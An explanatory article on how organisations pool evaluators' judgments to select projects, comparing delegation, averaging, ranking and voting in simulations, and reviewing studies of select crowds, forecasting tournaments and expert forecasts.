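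Ranking did best up to a spread of about 2, and delegation did best above that. Delegation peaked at a spread of 3.33, as in the table, and came close to the theoretical maximum. It needed only 100 readings, compared with 300 for the pooling rules, though the simulation does not penalize extra readings. When the spread was small, choosing thirty projects instead of ten brought averaging closer to ranking.

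Delegation takes the lead later in the simulation than in the table, where averaging loses its advantage at 1.4. This is probably mainly because ranking limits the effect of extreme scores, which matter more in selection than the mean squared noise suggests. With evaluators at 3, 5 and 7, a mediocre candidate of quality 0 in field 0 is 3 units from the nearest evaluator, who will score it above 4 about 9% of the time. If the nearest evaluator were only 1 unit away, this would happen about once in 30,000 times. The top of a list of raw scores therefore fills up with candidates whose evaluators knew little about them. An organisation that knew the distances could discount such scores, but the one in the model takes them at face value.

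Voting did poorly throughout because of the ties described earlier. Widening the spread to 2.5 reduces the number of candidates with all three votes from 31 to 28, and widening it to 5 reduces the number to 23, which is still far too many for ten places. But a wide spread hurts voting less than it hurts the other rules, because an evaluator who is far from a candidate's field can at worst cast one wrong vote. When the organisation chose thirty projects and the spread was wide, voting did about as well as averaging.

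Böttcher and Klingebiel also considered giving the whole list to one person. The best choice is the evaluator in the middle, whose mean squared noise over the pool is 8.33. At a spread of 3.33, picking one of the outer evaluators by mistake would raise it to 19.44. In the simulations, relying on the middle evaluator alone was almost always worse than pooling.

The order of the rules stayed broadly the same when Böttcher and Klingebiel changed the mix of candidates. In one version, quality followed a bell curve, so most candidates were mediocre, and voting did much better. In another, about 70% of candidates had negative quality and only about 5% were better than 4, which is closer to what an investor looking for a rare success faces. But delegation's advantage shrank when the organisation could choose only one project from a shortlist of thirty. In that case, even perfect delegation was not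 visibly better than ranking at intermediate spreads.

### When the pool is broader than the evaluators' knowledge

Whether a spread of expertise is wide or narrow depends on the breadth of the pool. Three evaluators with a spread of 3.33 cover a pool that runs from 0 to 10 as well as three evaluators can. If the foundation opens its call to more subjects, so that the fields run from −5 to 15, and keeps the same evaluators, the mean squared noise rises from 0.93 to 10.2 under delegation and from 5.25 to 13.6 under averaging. Delegation is still less noisy, but it loses most of its advantage because many candidates are now far from every evaluator's expertise. To restore that advantage, the foundation would have to double the spread of its evaluators.

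The pool of candidates can also change. Böttcher and Klingebiel repeat an example from Csaszar and Eggers, in which the change from analogue to digital photography made part of Polaroid's expertise less useful for choosing projects. In the model, such a change shifts the candidates' fields along the line while the evaluators stay where they were.

Suppose the fields now run from 15 to 25, outside everyone's knowledge. Delegation sends every candidate to the evaluator at 25/3, who is 11.7 units away on average. The mean squared noise is about 144 under delegation and about 80 under averaging. The evaluator at 25/3 is still the best judge available, but only by a small margin, so averaging three poor readings reduces noise more than relying on the slightly better one.

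The reversal depends on how much closer the nearest evaluator is to a candidate than the others are. If the other two evaluators are equally far from the candidate, delegation is less noisy than averaging only when they are more than twice as far away as the nearest one (with N evaluators, more than √(N + 1) times as far). Most candidates in a well-covered pool meet this condition, but for a candidate in field 20, the other two evaluators are only about 1.3 and 1.6 times as far away as the nearest, so averaging is better.

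Averaging does better than delegation here, but neither works well. If one candidate is five points better than another, or half the range of quality, averaging picks the better one roughly 65% of the time and delegation roughly 62%. In the original pool, the figures would be about 94% for averaging and more than 99% for delegation. Recruiting one person who knows the new field would improve the choice far more than changing the rule.

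Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations show the same tendency. After a partial shift, with fields from 5 to 15, ranking beat perfect delegation up to a spread of about 5, compared with about 2 in the original pool. Ranking stayed ahead at wider spreads the further the pool moved from the evaluators. They conclude that organisations whose evaluators are fairly similar should use ranking when their market is changing radically.

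### Sending a candidate to the wrong evaluator

Delegation works only if somebody knows which evaluator fits which candidate. Csaszar and Eggers model mistakes in this matching with an error parameter, here called d, which Böttcher and Klingebiel adopt. It runs from 0, where every candidate goes to the best-matched evaluator, to 1, where the organisation assigns candidates at random. With three evaluators, a candidate reaches the right one with probability 1 − 2d/3 and each of the others with probability d/3. When d is 0.2, the organisation assigns 87% of candidates correctly.

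Those errors removed most of delegation's advantage over ranking when the organisation chose ten projects, but they mattered less when it chose thirty.

A few wrong assignments add a lot of noise to delegation. With evaluators at 5/3, 5 and 25/3, the mean squared noise is 0.93 for a correctly assigned candidate and about 23 for a misassigned one. At d = 0.2, the average over all candidates is 3.9, four times the figure for perfect delegation. The 13% of candidates sent to the wrong evaluator account for nearly four fifths of that average. Delegation is still less noisy than averaging until d reaches about 0.29, where 81% of assignments are correct.

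Misassigned candidates also have more than their share of very high scores. Under the model's assumptions, they would take between two and three of the ten places, although they are only 13 of the 100 candidates. If the organisation chooses thirty, they take between four and five places, which is close to their share of the pool. Choosing more candidates lowers the score needed, so good candidates who were scored accurately can get in alongside those who scored high by luck.

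It is hard to say how often real organisations make such mistakes because, as Böttcher and Klingebiel point out, studies rarely show what would have happened if a project had gone to someone else. They suspect that mistakes are common with innovative projects, which by definition cover new ground, and suggest that this is one reason journals and grant agencies ask several reviewers. For the foundation, the risk depends on the call for proposals. It is easy to match a reader to a proposal in crystallography, but a proposal that founds a new subfield has no obvious reader.

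### Approving projects one at a time

Csaszar and Eggers found that, for projects judged one at a time, delegation is the most effective structure when the firm's people have diverse expertise, the firm can delegate accurately, and its knowledge fits what the environment requires. If these conditions fail, voting or averaging may be best, depending on how broad the firm's knowledge is.

Böttcher and Klingebiel's results mostly agree with this, but delegation needs a wider spread of expertise to win when the organisation has to select among projects, at least if it can fund only a few. The usual ranking of voting and averaging also reverses, as described earlier.

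Selection is harder than approval because approval only requires knowing whether a project is better than nothing. Noise that rarely affects approvals can therefore lead to the wrong choice among good candidates. For example, an evaluator at a distance of 2 from a project of quality 3 will wrongly give it a negative score about 7% of the time. If the same evaluator compares it with a project of quality 4 at the same distance, the weaker project will get the higher score about 36% of the time.

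This also explains why voting did better with the bell curve. When most candidates have a quality near zero, the main task is to tell which are worth anything at all, and a yes or no is enough for that. Csaszar and Eggers studied roughly the situation of a foundation that accepts applications all year and funds everything above a fixed standard, while Böttcher and Klingebiel studied roughly that of a foundation that awards ten grants in an annual round.

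### Where the assumptions matter

The assumption that one number can describe a field matters because three people cover a plane less well than a line. Böttcher and Klingebiel considered describing expertise along several dimensions but did not expect this to change the comparison of rules much. Suppose proposals also differ in method, on a second scale from 0 (purely theoretical) to 10 (purely experimental). The evaluators are still at 5/3, 5 and 25/3 by subject, and all three are at 5 by method. If noise still equals distance, the mean squared noise is 9.3 under delegation and 8.0 under averaging, so delegation loses its advantage. Placing the three people better would restore some of it, but covering both scales as finely as before would take nine specialists.

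A line also misrepresents proposals that combine distant subjects. The model would place a project that is half chemistry and half ecology in the middle, where a physiologist would judge it perfectly. In reality it probably needs a chemist and an ecologist, each of whom understands half of it.

The assumption of independent errors favours averaging, but it is least plausible where averaging does better than delegation. When the candidates fall outside everyone's expertise, evaluators have to rely mostly on what they can all see, such as the applicant's reputation or the excitement around a technology. In the pool from 15 to 25, averaging is less noisy than delegation only if the evaluators' errors correlate at less than about 0.42. The errors in professional forecasts of US growth that Diebold and colleagues studied correlated at 0.80 or more. If the errors of people outside a field correlate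 that strongly, averaging three of their judgments is noisier than relying on the nearest evaluator alone.

Shared error also makes the choice of rule less important in a well-covered pool. If all evaluators share an error with a variance of 4, the mean squared error rises from 0.93 to 4.9 for delegation and from 5.25 to 9.2 for averaging. Averaging's error is then only about twice delegation's, and no assignment of evaluators can reduce the error below 4.

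Sharapov and Dahlander (2025), in *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors*, found what looks like a shared error of this kind at AppCampus, a programme in Finland that gave developers €20,000 to €70,000 to make apps for Microsoft's Windows Phone. They analysed 3,580 funding decisions and, unusually, also searched app stores and other sources to find out how the rejected ideas had done. AppCampus used three selection processes in three years, and the last added more layers of screening and put more emphasis on applicants' track records. The average submission got better, but evaluators made more mistakes, especially by funding more projects that failed. But the differences between the three processes were fairly small, and AppCampus changed several things at once, so the effect of any single change is hard to isolate.

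Sharapov and Dahlander's interviews and data suggest that evaluators relied too much on past success in a business where luck mattered more than they assumed. A specialist who believed in track records would make the same mistake as a panel that did.

AppCampus also shows how applicants can respond to the selection rule. In the simulations, the pool stays the same whichever rule the organisation uses. At AppCampus, some developers with earlier successes submitted marginal projects and put less effort into them, while the programme passed over newcomers who may have had good ideas. A rule that looks accurate on a fixed pool can therefore do badly once applicants learn what it rewards.

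Evaluators may also respond to the rules. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) describes two experiments in which the number of votes required for approval changed how people voted. Böttcher and Klingebiel assume that evaluators report what they believe, and argue that ranking leaves little room for manipulation because nobody can inflate a score. That seems too optimistic, because an evaluator who wants to help a favourite can rank its strongest rival last. With 100 candidates, a rival moved from second place to last loses 98 points. Averaging is still easier to manipulate, unless the organisation restricts the range of scores.

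Delegation gives a self-interested evaluator the most power, because the evaluator whose expertise best matches a proposal often has a stake in its field. Sharapov and Dahlander cite earlier research in which managers tended to favour projects from their own divisions. If only the chemist adds a point to chemistry proposals, each one gains a full point under delegation, but only a third of a point when the foundation averages three evaluators' scores.

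## How crowd size, pool size and the pooling rule move the crossover

With three evaluators who cover the pool well, delegation beats every way of pooling their judgments. But each added evaluator reduces the noise in the pooled score, so Böttcher and Klingebiel looked for the crowd size at which pooling overtakes three specialists who always receive the right candidates. Ranking overtakes them with about 13 evaluators and averaging with about 15. Voting needs 45 or more to match delegation at every spread of expertise.

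They cite IBM as a guide to what is feasible. It had 25 employees review projects in its internal iFundIT programme, though not everyone reviewed every project. A company like that could find 13 or 15 reviewers, but probably not 45. If 15 people each read the foundation's 100 proposals, they would do 1,500 readings only to match three specialists who do 100.

### Where the thresholds come from

The crossover follows mostly from the distances in the model, where noise variance is squared distance. If k specialists divide the line of fields equally, a candidate is on average k times closer to its specialist than to a single evaluator in the middle, so the noise variance is k² times smaller. Averaging N evaluators who all work in the middle divides the variance by N, so a crowd of them needs k² members to match the specialists, or nine to match three. If the crowd's fields are spread over the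 whole line, its members' mean squared distance from a candidate is about twice as large, so the crowd must be about twice as large.

The simulated crowds have the same spread as the specialists they are compared with, so they fall between these two cases. The table shows how many people must average their scores to match the mean squared noise of well-placed specialists.

| Specialists | Crowd in the middle | Crowd with the specialists' spread | Crowd across the whole line |
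|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| 5 | 25 | 42 | 51 |
| 10 | 100 | 182 | 201 |

For three specialists, the third column gives 14, close to the simulated 15. The small difference probably arises because the top ten depends on how noise varies across candidates as well as on its average. Specialists judge some candidates almost perfectly and others less well, while a crowd's accuracy is more even. When specialists and a crowd have the same mean squared noise, the specialists choose a slightly better top ten.

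An organisation with five good specialists, rather than three, would need a crowd of 25 to 51 to match them, which is at least as many people as IBM recruited.

These sizes also assume independent errors. A crowd in the middle of the line needs 16 members instead of nine to match three specialists if its errors correlate at 0.05, and 81 if they correlate at 0.1. If the correlation is above 1/k², or 0.11 for three specialists, no crowd is large enough. The simulated thresholds of 13 and 15 are therefore best read as minimums.

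### Votes, ranks and means

With three evaluators, voting did badly because it left about 31 candidates tied for ten places. A larger crowd breaks some of these ties, but its votes still measure familiarity as well as quality.

Suppose 45 evaluators all work in the same field. If a candidate of quality 1 is half a unit from that field, 98% of them judge it better than nothing, so it gets about 44 votes. A candidate of quality 5, the best possible, gets only about 38 votes if it is five units away, because 16% of the evaluators mistakenly judge it worthless. In a bigger crowd, the vote shares would tend to be closer to these percentages, but the weaker candidate would still win. In the simulations, voting by evaluators with identical expertise hardly improved even when the crowd grew tenfold.

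As a partial remedy, Böttcher and Klingebiel suggest letting each evaluator approve only as many candidates as the organisation can fund. This makes finer distinctions near the top of the list, where they matter, and coarser ones at the bottom. It also removes the need for a fixed standard, which causes trouble when the quality of applications changes from year to year. Arbuzov simulated choosing ten candidates from 100 while the average quality of the pool drifted unnoticed. Taking the ten highest scores always captured 96% of the quality a perfect selector would have found. Requiring a minimum score set in advance captured less, between 64% and 85%, mostly because it left places unfilled.

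Ranking and averaging both make finer distinctions than voting. With three evaluators of the same expertise, ranking included the best of the 100 projects in its top ten about 63% of the time, and averaging about 58%. The three-candidate example from the first section shows why ranking did better. The best candidate lost under averaging because evaluator B gave it −11.7, when any score above −5.5 would have been enough. It would have won under ranking even if B had given it −1,000.

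A larger crowd needs this protection less. B's score was 14.7 points too low, which lowers the mean of three scores by 4.9 points but the mean of fifty by only 0.3. Ranking still discards information about how far apart the candidates are. Böttcher and Klingebiel compare this to the choice between a median and a mean. The median is safer in a small sample with outliers, but the mean is more precise when errors follow a bell curve. In their simulations, averaging beat ranking once the crowd had more than about ten members. With identical expertise, averaging led by 2.6% in a crowd of 100 and 3.1% in a crowd of 1,000.

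The lead persists even in huge crowds because ranking has an error that more evaluators can't remove. An evaluator who overrates an excellent candidate can rank it no higher than first, but one who underrates it can rank it anywhere. Noise therefore pushes the best candidates down the list, most of all in the fields the evaluators know least. A very large crowd from the middle of the line would, on average, rank a candidate of quality 5 at the edge above 78% of the pool, and a candidate of only quality 3.5 in the crowd's own field above 80%.

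The simulated thresholds are not fully consistent. If averaging beats ranking in crowds above ten, it should also overtake delegation first, yet ranking overtakes delegation at 13 evaluators and averaging at 15. All three figures are approximate and the best rule varies with the spread of expertise, so a foundation with a dozen readers has little reason to choose between averaging and ranking on this basis.

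In the model, evaluators score each of the 100 projects separately and the organisation sorts the scores into a list, so nobody has to do the ranking, which people seem to find hard. *Scoring vs. Ranking* (Cui, Kumar Pm and Gonçalves, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people were more likely to pick out the best of eight ideas when they scored them than when they ranked them. With three ideas, the two methods did about equally well. A foundation that wants to pool by rank should probably ask its readers for scores and work out the ranks itself.

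That only works if the scores are fine enough to separate the candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had the AI model GPT-5 score answers to the same question from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and two similar answers got the same score about 67% of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of answers, choosing by score achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Asking the model which answer was better achieved 61%, mainly because the model rarely called a tie.

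### How much a larger pool is worth

Pool size determines how good the best candidate is likely to be. If quality and errors both follow a bell curve, the candidate with the highest score will on average be better than the pool's mean by

σ × ρ × m

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, ρ is the correlation between scores and true quality, and m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. This maximum is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Animal breeders use the same relationship to predict how much a herd will improve if they breed from the best animals. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies it to AI systems that generate several changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best.

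If the variance of quality is 1, the correlation ρ is 1/√(1 + pooled error). The table uses the experts and generalists from the section on crowd accuracy.

| Who scores every candidate | Pooled error | Correlation | Top pick from 10 | Top pick from 100 | Top pick from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 4.00 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| One expert | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
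| Three experts | 0.533 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 2.03 | 2.62 |
| 100 generalists | 0.436 | 0.83 | 1.28 | 2.09 | 2.70 |

The group with the higher correlation does better here at every pool size, but its lead grows with the pool. The crowd's lead over the three experts is 0.04 in a pool of 10, 0.07 in a pool of 100 and 0.09 in a pool of 1,000. But the number of readings grows in proportion to the pool, so a crowd that reads everything gains less per reading as the pool grows.

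With 100 proposals, the crowd needs 10,000 readings and the experts need 300. Suppose one standard deviation of quality is worth $1 million and an expert charges $100 a reading. If the foundation funds a single proposal, the crowd pays for itself only if generalists charge less than about $10 a reading. If it funds ten, it gains from the crowd's better judgment on all of them, and the limit rises to about $50. Fifty dollars might be reasonable for reading a short product idea, but a research proposal can take hours to read.

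The foundation could also spend its money on attracting more proposals. Three experts reading 130 proposals would make a top pick about as good as the crowd's pick from 100, with 390 readings instead of 10,000. This assumes the extra 30 proposals are as good as the others, which may not be true if the strongest applicants already apply.

A larger pool also helps less when quality has a ceiling. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's standard model, no candidate can be better than 5, and a perfect judge's top pick averages 4.1 from a pool of 10 and 4.9 from a pool of 100. They found that the size of the pool and the budget rarely changed which pooling rules did better than others. In one exception, averaging did better than ranking when three evaluators with the same expertise chose one candidate from a pool of fewer than about ten. But when the evaluators' expertise varied widely, ranking did better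 even with two candidates.

The correlation in the formula must be measured among candidates who compete with each other. Across all 5,000 questions, the scores from Landesberg's AI judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but much of that came from recognising that some questions got better answers than others. Among the four answers to a single question, the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the highest-scoring answer achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. Similarly, if a funder pools scores from several years and some years attract much better proposals, its reviewers may appear accurate even though they can hardly tell which proposals within a year are better.

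### Why the winner's score is too high

The winning candidate's score usually overstates its quality, because a candidate wins partly by being good and partly by being lucky with its evaluators. When three experts score 100 candidates, their top pick's average score is 3.11 points above the pool's mean, but its true quality is only 2.03 points above. A single generalist's top pick scores 5.61 points above the mean, and its true quality is 1.12 points above. The winner tends to be luckier when there are more candidates.

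Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when no individual estimate is biased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best one then needs less luck to be chosen. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their simulation contained an error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the options are one point apart, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At that distance, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

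Their remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it, and to move less reliable estimates further. With the three experts, 65% of the variance in scores reflects true quality, so the foundation should multiply the winner's 3.11 by 0.65, which gives 2.03. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice, because every candidate's score shrinks by the same proportion.

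Under delegation, adjusting scores for the reader's error variance can change the choice. Suppose a specialist with an error variance of 0.25 scores one proposal 2 points above the mean, and a poorly matched reader with an error variance of 4 scores a second proposal 4 points above. The adjusted scores are 1.6 and 0.8, so the first proposal should win.

A foundation that approves projects one at a time has the same problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes a harmful change whose true effect is one standard deviation of noise below zero. Measurements of the effect are correct on average, but 16% of them make the change look beneficial, and those are too high by an average of 1.5 standard deviations. If most applications are bad, many of the approved ones will be bad projects that scored too high. Having new readers score the finalists gives a fairer estimate, unless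 the new readers share the old ones' errors.

### More candidates than anyone can read

The simulations assume that an evaluator judges the hundredth candidate as carefully as the first. Real pools can be too large for that. According to netidee's *Crowd Evaluations* (2022), a post by a researcher at WU Vienna, the public sent BP more than 120,000 suggestions after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and Google needed 3,000 employees to assess over 150,000 submissions to one of its contests. The post also cites an estimate that a large company spends about $500 and four hours evaluating one idea. At that rate, evaluating Google's submissions would have cost $75 million.

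One way to handle a large pool is to split it into batches. Böttcher and Klingebiel gave each evaluator ten of the 100 candidates. They used ten evaluators for delegation and thirty for the pooling rules, so each candidate was still read once under delegation and three times under pooling. They assigned the batches either at random or by expertise. To match by expertise, they ordered candidates and evaluators by field, then gave the first ten candidates to the first evaluator under delegation or the first three under pooling, and so on.

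Matching evaluators to candidates did better than random assignment, especially when the evaluators' expertise was widely spread. If thirty evaluators cover the whole line evenly and three random ones read each candidate, the mean squared noise of the average score is about 5.6. If the three closest evaluators read each candidate instead, it falls to about 0.05 with the same 300 readings. Matching gives the foundation the benefits of both delegation and pooling, but the foundation has to know thirty people's fields well enough to assign the proposals correctly.

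Ranking works less well when each evaluator sees only a batch of the candidates. Three evaluators who each rank ten candidates can give a candidate any total from 0 to 27 points, so with 100 candidates there are many ties. A candidate's position also depends on which others happen to be in its batch. Averaging improved relative to ranking in these simulations, at least when the spread of expertise was fairly small.

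Letting each batch's evaluators fund their own favourite is usually a mistake. About a third of random batches of ten contain none of the ten best candidates, and others contain several. Even perfect judges who each funded the best candidate in their batch would together fund only 6.7 of the ten best on average, with a total quality of 40.9 instead of 44.6. Ranking lost less than the other rules from this decentralisation, because the winner of one batch usually has more points than the runner-up of another.

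In *Comparing Pineapples with Lilikois*, Banken, Seeber and Maier (2019) showed each of 66 online workers 30 ideas from a contest for virtual-reality apps, in batches of five, and asked them to throw out the bad ones. Workers given batches of similar ideas classified 50.7% correctly, compared with 44.2% for workers given random batches, and found the task less effortful.

Both figures are worse than tossing a coin would give, mainly because most of the ideas were bad and the workers rejected only about a third of them. A worker in the random group who rejected everything would have scored 78%. The rejection rates are more informative. Workers with random sets rejected 36% of the bad ideas and 28% of the good ones, while those with similar sets rejected 43% and 30%. Grouping similar ideas seems to have helped a little, but individual workers were poor judges in both groups. The comparison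 is uncertain because all the similar ideas were entertainment apps, which may have been easier to judge, and because two of the researchers decided which ideas were good.

Crowds may filter ideas better if they look for the worst ones. In *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons*, Klein and Garcia (2015) divided past and present members of a university laboratory into three groups of about 20 and gave them 48 ideas for making the lab more productive. One group rated every idea from 1 to 5. The second distributed ten "stars" among the ideas most likely to be excellent, and the third distributed ten "lemons" among those least likely to be. An expert committee had already identified 19 of the 48 ideas as good. Accuracy is the chance that a group placed a randomly chosen good idea above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 0.5.

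| Method | Accuracy | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|
| Lemons for the worst ideas | 0.89 | 24 |
| Rating every idea | 0.74 | 75 |
| Stars for the best ideas | 0.62 | 25 |

Klein and Garcia explain that an excellent idea has to be good in every respect, while one serious flaw is enough to rule an idea out. Someone who knows what things cost can reject an unaffordable idea without knowing whether it would work. However, the experiment measured only agreement with a committee, and it tested whether the crowd could separate the better 19 ideas from the other 29, which is easier than finding the best few.

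Rejecting bad ideas therefore seems most useful as a first stage. *When Crowds Give You Lemons* (Lykourentzou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) combined lemons with a display that showed voters a wider variety of ideas. This method removed half the ideas and kept 94% of the best ones. If the foundation could do as well, its specialists would read only 50 proposals, and the first stage would remove, on average, fewer than one of the ten best.

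Whether to pay for more evaluators or better-informed ones depends on the pooling rule as well as the budget. In *Costs of collective wisdom*, Querbes, Bleda and Healey (2021) simulated organisations that divided scarce resources between improving members' knowledge of the options and including more members in the decision. Whether voting, averaging or delegation worked best depended on this split.

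As an averaging crowd grows, better information soon reduces its error more than extra members do. The fifty generalists from the earlier comparison have a pooled error of 0.47. Doubling their number reduces it to 0.44. Giving the original fifty enough information to cut their error variance by a tenth reduces it to 0.42, provided the information doesn't make their errors more alike.

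## Tests against known answers: whole crowds, chosen few and single experts

An organisation can also improve a crowd by keeping only the members who have been accurate in the past and averaging their judgments. This small group is called a select crowd. Researchers can compare select crowds with whole crowds and single experts wherever the right answers eventually become known.

### The best judge, the top few and everyone

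*The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, compares whole crowds, chosen few and single experts in simulations and in 90 existing data sets. Averaging the answers of five judges with good records was accurate under a wide range of conditions.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an earlier manuscript by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, gives detailed results for 40 sets of laboratory estimates and six US economic indicators. In the laboratory studies, nearly 1,400 people estimated things like temperatures, distances and prices. The economic data were about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. For each new question, the researchers ranked the judges by their earlier answers, using either the last round alone or all rounds so far. The table gives each method's error as a fraction of the average judge's error, so lower is better.

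| Whose judgment | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best judge in the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge over the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Select crowds, chosen on the last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Select crowds, chosen on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The figures for select crowds are averages over groups of two to ten. These groups clearly beat the best single judge in every comparison. They did slightly worse than the whole crowd in the laboratory studies when chosen on the last round, and slightly better in the other three cases. Only the economists chosen on the last round had a statistically significant lead. To beat the average of everyone, a group chosen on the whole record needed seven members in the laboratory data, while a group of economists chosen on the last round needed three in the economic data.

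The judge with the best past record did poorly because past winners are often lucky. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists whom the *Wall Street Journal* surveyed for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

People tend to underestimate averaging. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a committee of five who forecast attendance at film screenings and miss by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. Of these adults, 67 said the average of all five forecasts would miss by 30. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, it would miss by about 15, and the average of the best two members' forecasts would miss by about 11. An organisation that relied on one of those two members would have to pick the better one 88% of the time to do as well as averaging them.

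In another experiment, 80 students tried to earn money by choosing which of 11 real economists to follow over 24 forecasts of an interest rate. Half of them could follow either one economist or the average of all 11, and they followed a single economist 80% of the time. The others could also average any subset, and they mostly chose small groups, especially pairs. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have done by averaging all 11 every time. Always averaging all 11 gave an average error of 0.48. Always averaging the top two from the last period would have given 0.51, the top three 0.47, and the best group size, six, 0.46. So a select crowd can do slightly worse than the whole crowd if it is too small, and here even the best size reduced the error by only about 4%.

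### Sixty thousand football managers

Most of these tests involve estimating a number. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied a task closer to selection, with a much larger crowd. In the Fantasy Premier League, each manager has an imaginary team of 15 real footballers and earns points when those players do well in real matches. Every week the manager names one captain, whose points count double. Goldstein and colleagues treated each captaincy as a vote for that player. A group's choice each week was its most popular captain, and its score was the total points those captains earned over the 38 weeks of the 2012/13 season.

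The data covered the weekly choices and past results of 61,635 managers. A simple statistical model ranked them by how many seasons they had played and how well they had placed, using only information from before the season began. The model had been fitted to other managers, and it explained 21% of the variation in their scores, so luck and unmeasured skill accounted for most of the differences.

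| Whose choice of captain | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| One manager picked at random | 212 |
| One manager picked at random from the top 100 | 277 |
| The most popular choice of all 61,635 | about 280 |
| One manager picked at random from the top 10 | about 302 |
| The most popular choice of the top 10,000, or of fewer | over 300 |

About thirty random managers were enough to match the whole crowd, so the other 61,600 added almost nothing. Removing the weaker managers helped, and the cut didn't need to be severe. A group containing a sixth of all managers still scored over 300, although 93% of its members scored less than 300 on their own. Following one of the top ten managers worked about as well on average, but the result varied more depending on which one was followed.

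Goldstein and colleagues explain the decline in larger crowds with a model in which managers vote on which of two players is better. The best manager is right 80% of the time, and each one after that is a little closer to 50%. The ideal group is the top 61. By their formula, a majority of those 61 is right more than 99% of the time, while a majority of the top 10,000 is right only about 62% of the time, because thousands of near-random votes outweigh the informed ones.

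The football data are less controlled than a laboratory experiment. Managers could only choose a captain from the players they owned, and a budget limited whom they could own. The results also come from a single season. But the managers chose from several hundred players for their own reasons, and the researchers identified the better managers beforehand.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. After each season, it invited the top 2% of forecasters in each condition to become "superforecasters", who then worked separately from the rest. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues compared them with crowds more than three times as large on 136 questions from the final season in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024).

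Each type of crowd used two systems. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. In a prediction poll, they state probabilities, and an algorithm combines them. Poll participants could share information within teams, but each person gave their own forecast. Atanasov and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. For example, a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.18.

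| System | Large crowd | Elite crowd | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |
| Prediction poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |

The choice of people mattered much more than the choice between markets and polls, where the difference was not statistically significant. It also mattered more than sophisticated averaging. The large poll's algorithm gave its most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of a middling one, gave more weight to recent forecasts and pushed the final probability away from 50%. A plain average of the elite forecasters' predictions scored 0.166, which was better than the large poll's score.

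Fewer elite forecasters would have been enough to beat the large crowd. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the elite poll's forecasts using only some of its ten teams. With two teams, or 24 to 28 people, the plain average scored 0.176. All ten pairs they tried beat the large crowd, even when the crowd's forecasts were combined with its full algorithm.

Some of this advantage may come from the excellent teammates and workshop invitations the project gave its elite forecasters. Teammates can't explain all of it, because traders in the elite market worked alone and had nearly as large an advantage.

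The elite crowd's advantage would probably carry over to selection. Forecasts can be inaccurate because the probabilities are generally too high or too low, or because they don't separate events that happen from those that don't. Atanasov and colleagues split the Brier scores into these two parts and found that the elite crowds' entire advantage came from better separation. A funder needs the same ability to separate good projects from bad ones.

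These forecasters earned their status through accuracy, not credentials. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier work in which education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with forecasting accuracy. They also cite a comparison in which elite teams were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

### Experts, students and online workers forecast an experiment

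DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested credentials more directly. They had nearly 10,000 online workers alternately press the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. They randomly assigned the workers to 18 treatments, each with a different paragraph in the instructions. Some treatments offered money for points, while others offered a donation to charity or a comparison with other people. The researchers then gave 208 academic experts, mostly economists or psychologists who studied behaviour, the average scores from three treatments and asked them to forecast the other 15. Neither the experts nor the researchers had seen the results of those 15.

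The average of the 208 forecasts missed the true score by 93 points per treatment, about 5% of the typical score. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. Averaging the forecasts of a small group gave most of this improvement.

| Number of experts averaged | Mean error in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 |
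| 208 | 93 |

The 96% figure describes performance over all 15 treatments together. On a single treatment, an average of 37% of the experts came closer than the group, but they were different people each time. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* found something similar with questions from many subject areas. On a typical question, the crowd's answer beat only about 65% of individual answers, but the crowd never did badly, while even the best individuals sometimes did. An organisation that makes one decision may therefore find that many individuals did better than its crowd, but very few will do so consistently over many decisions.

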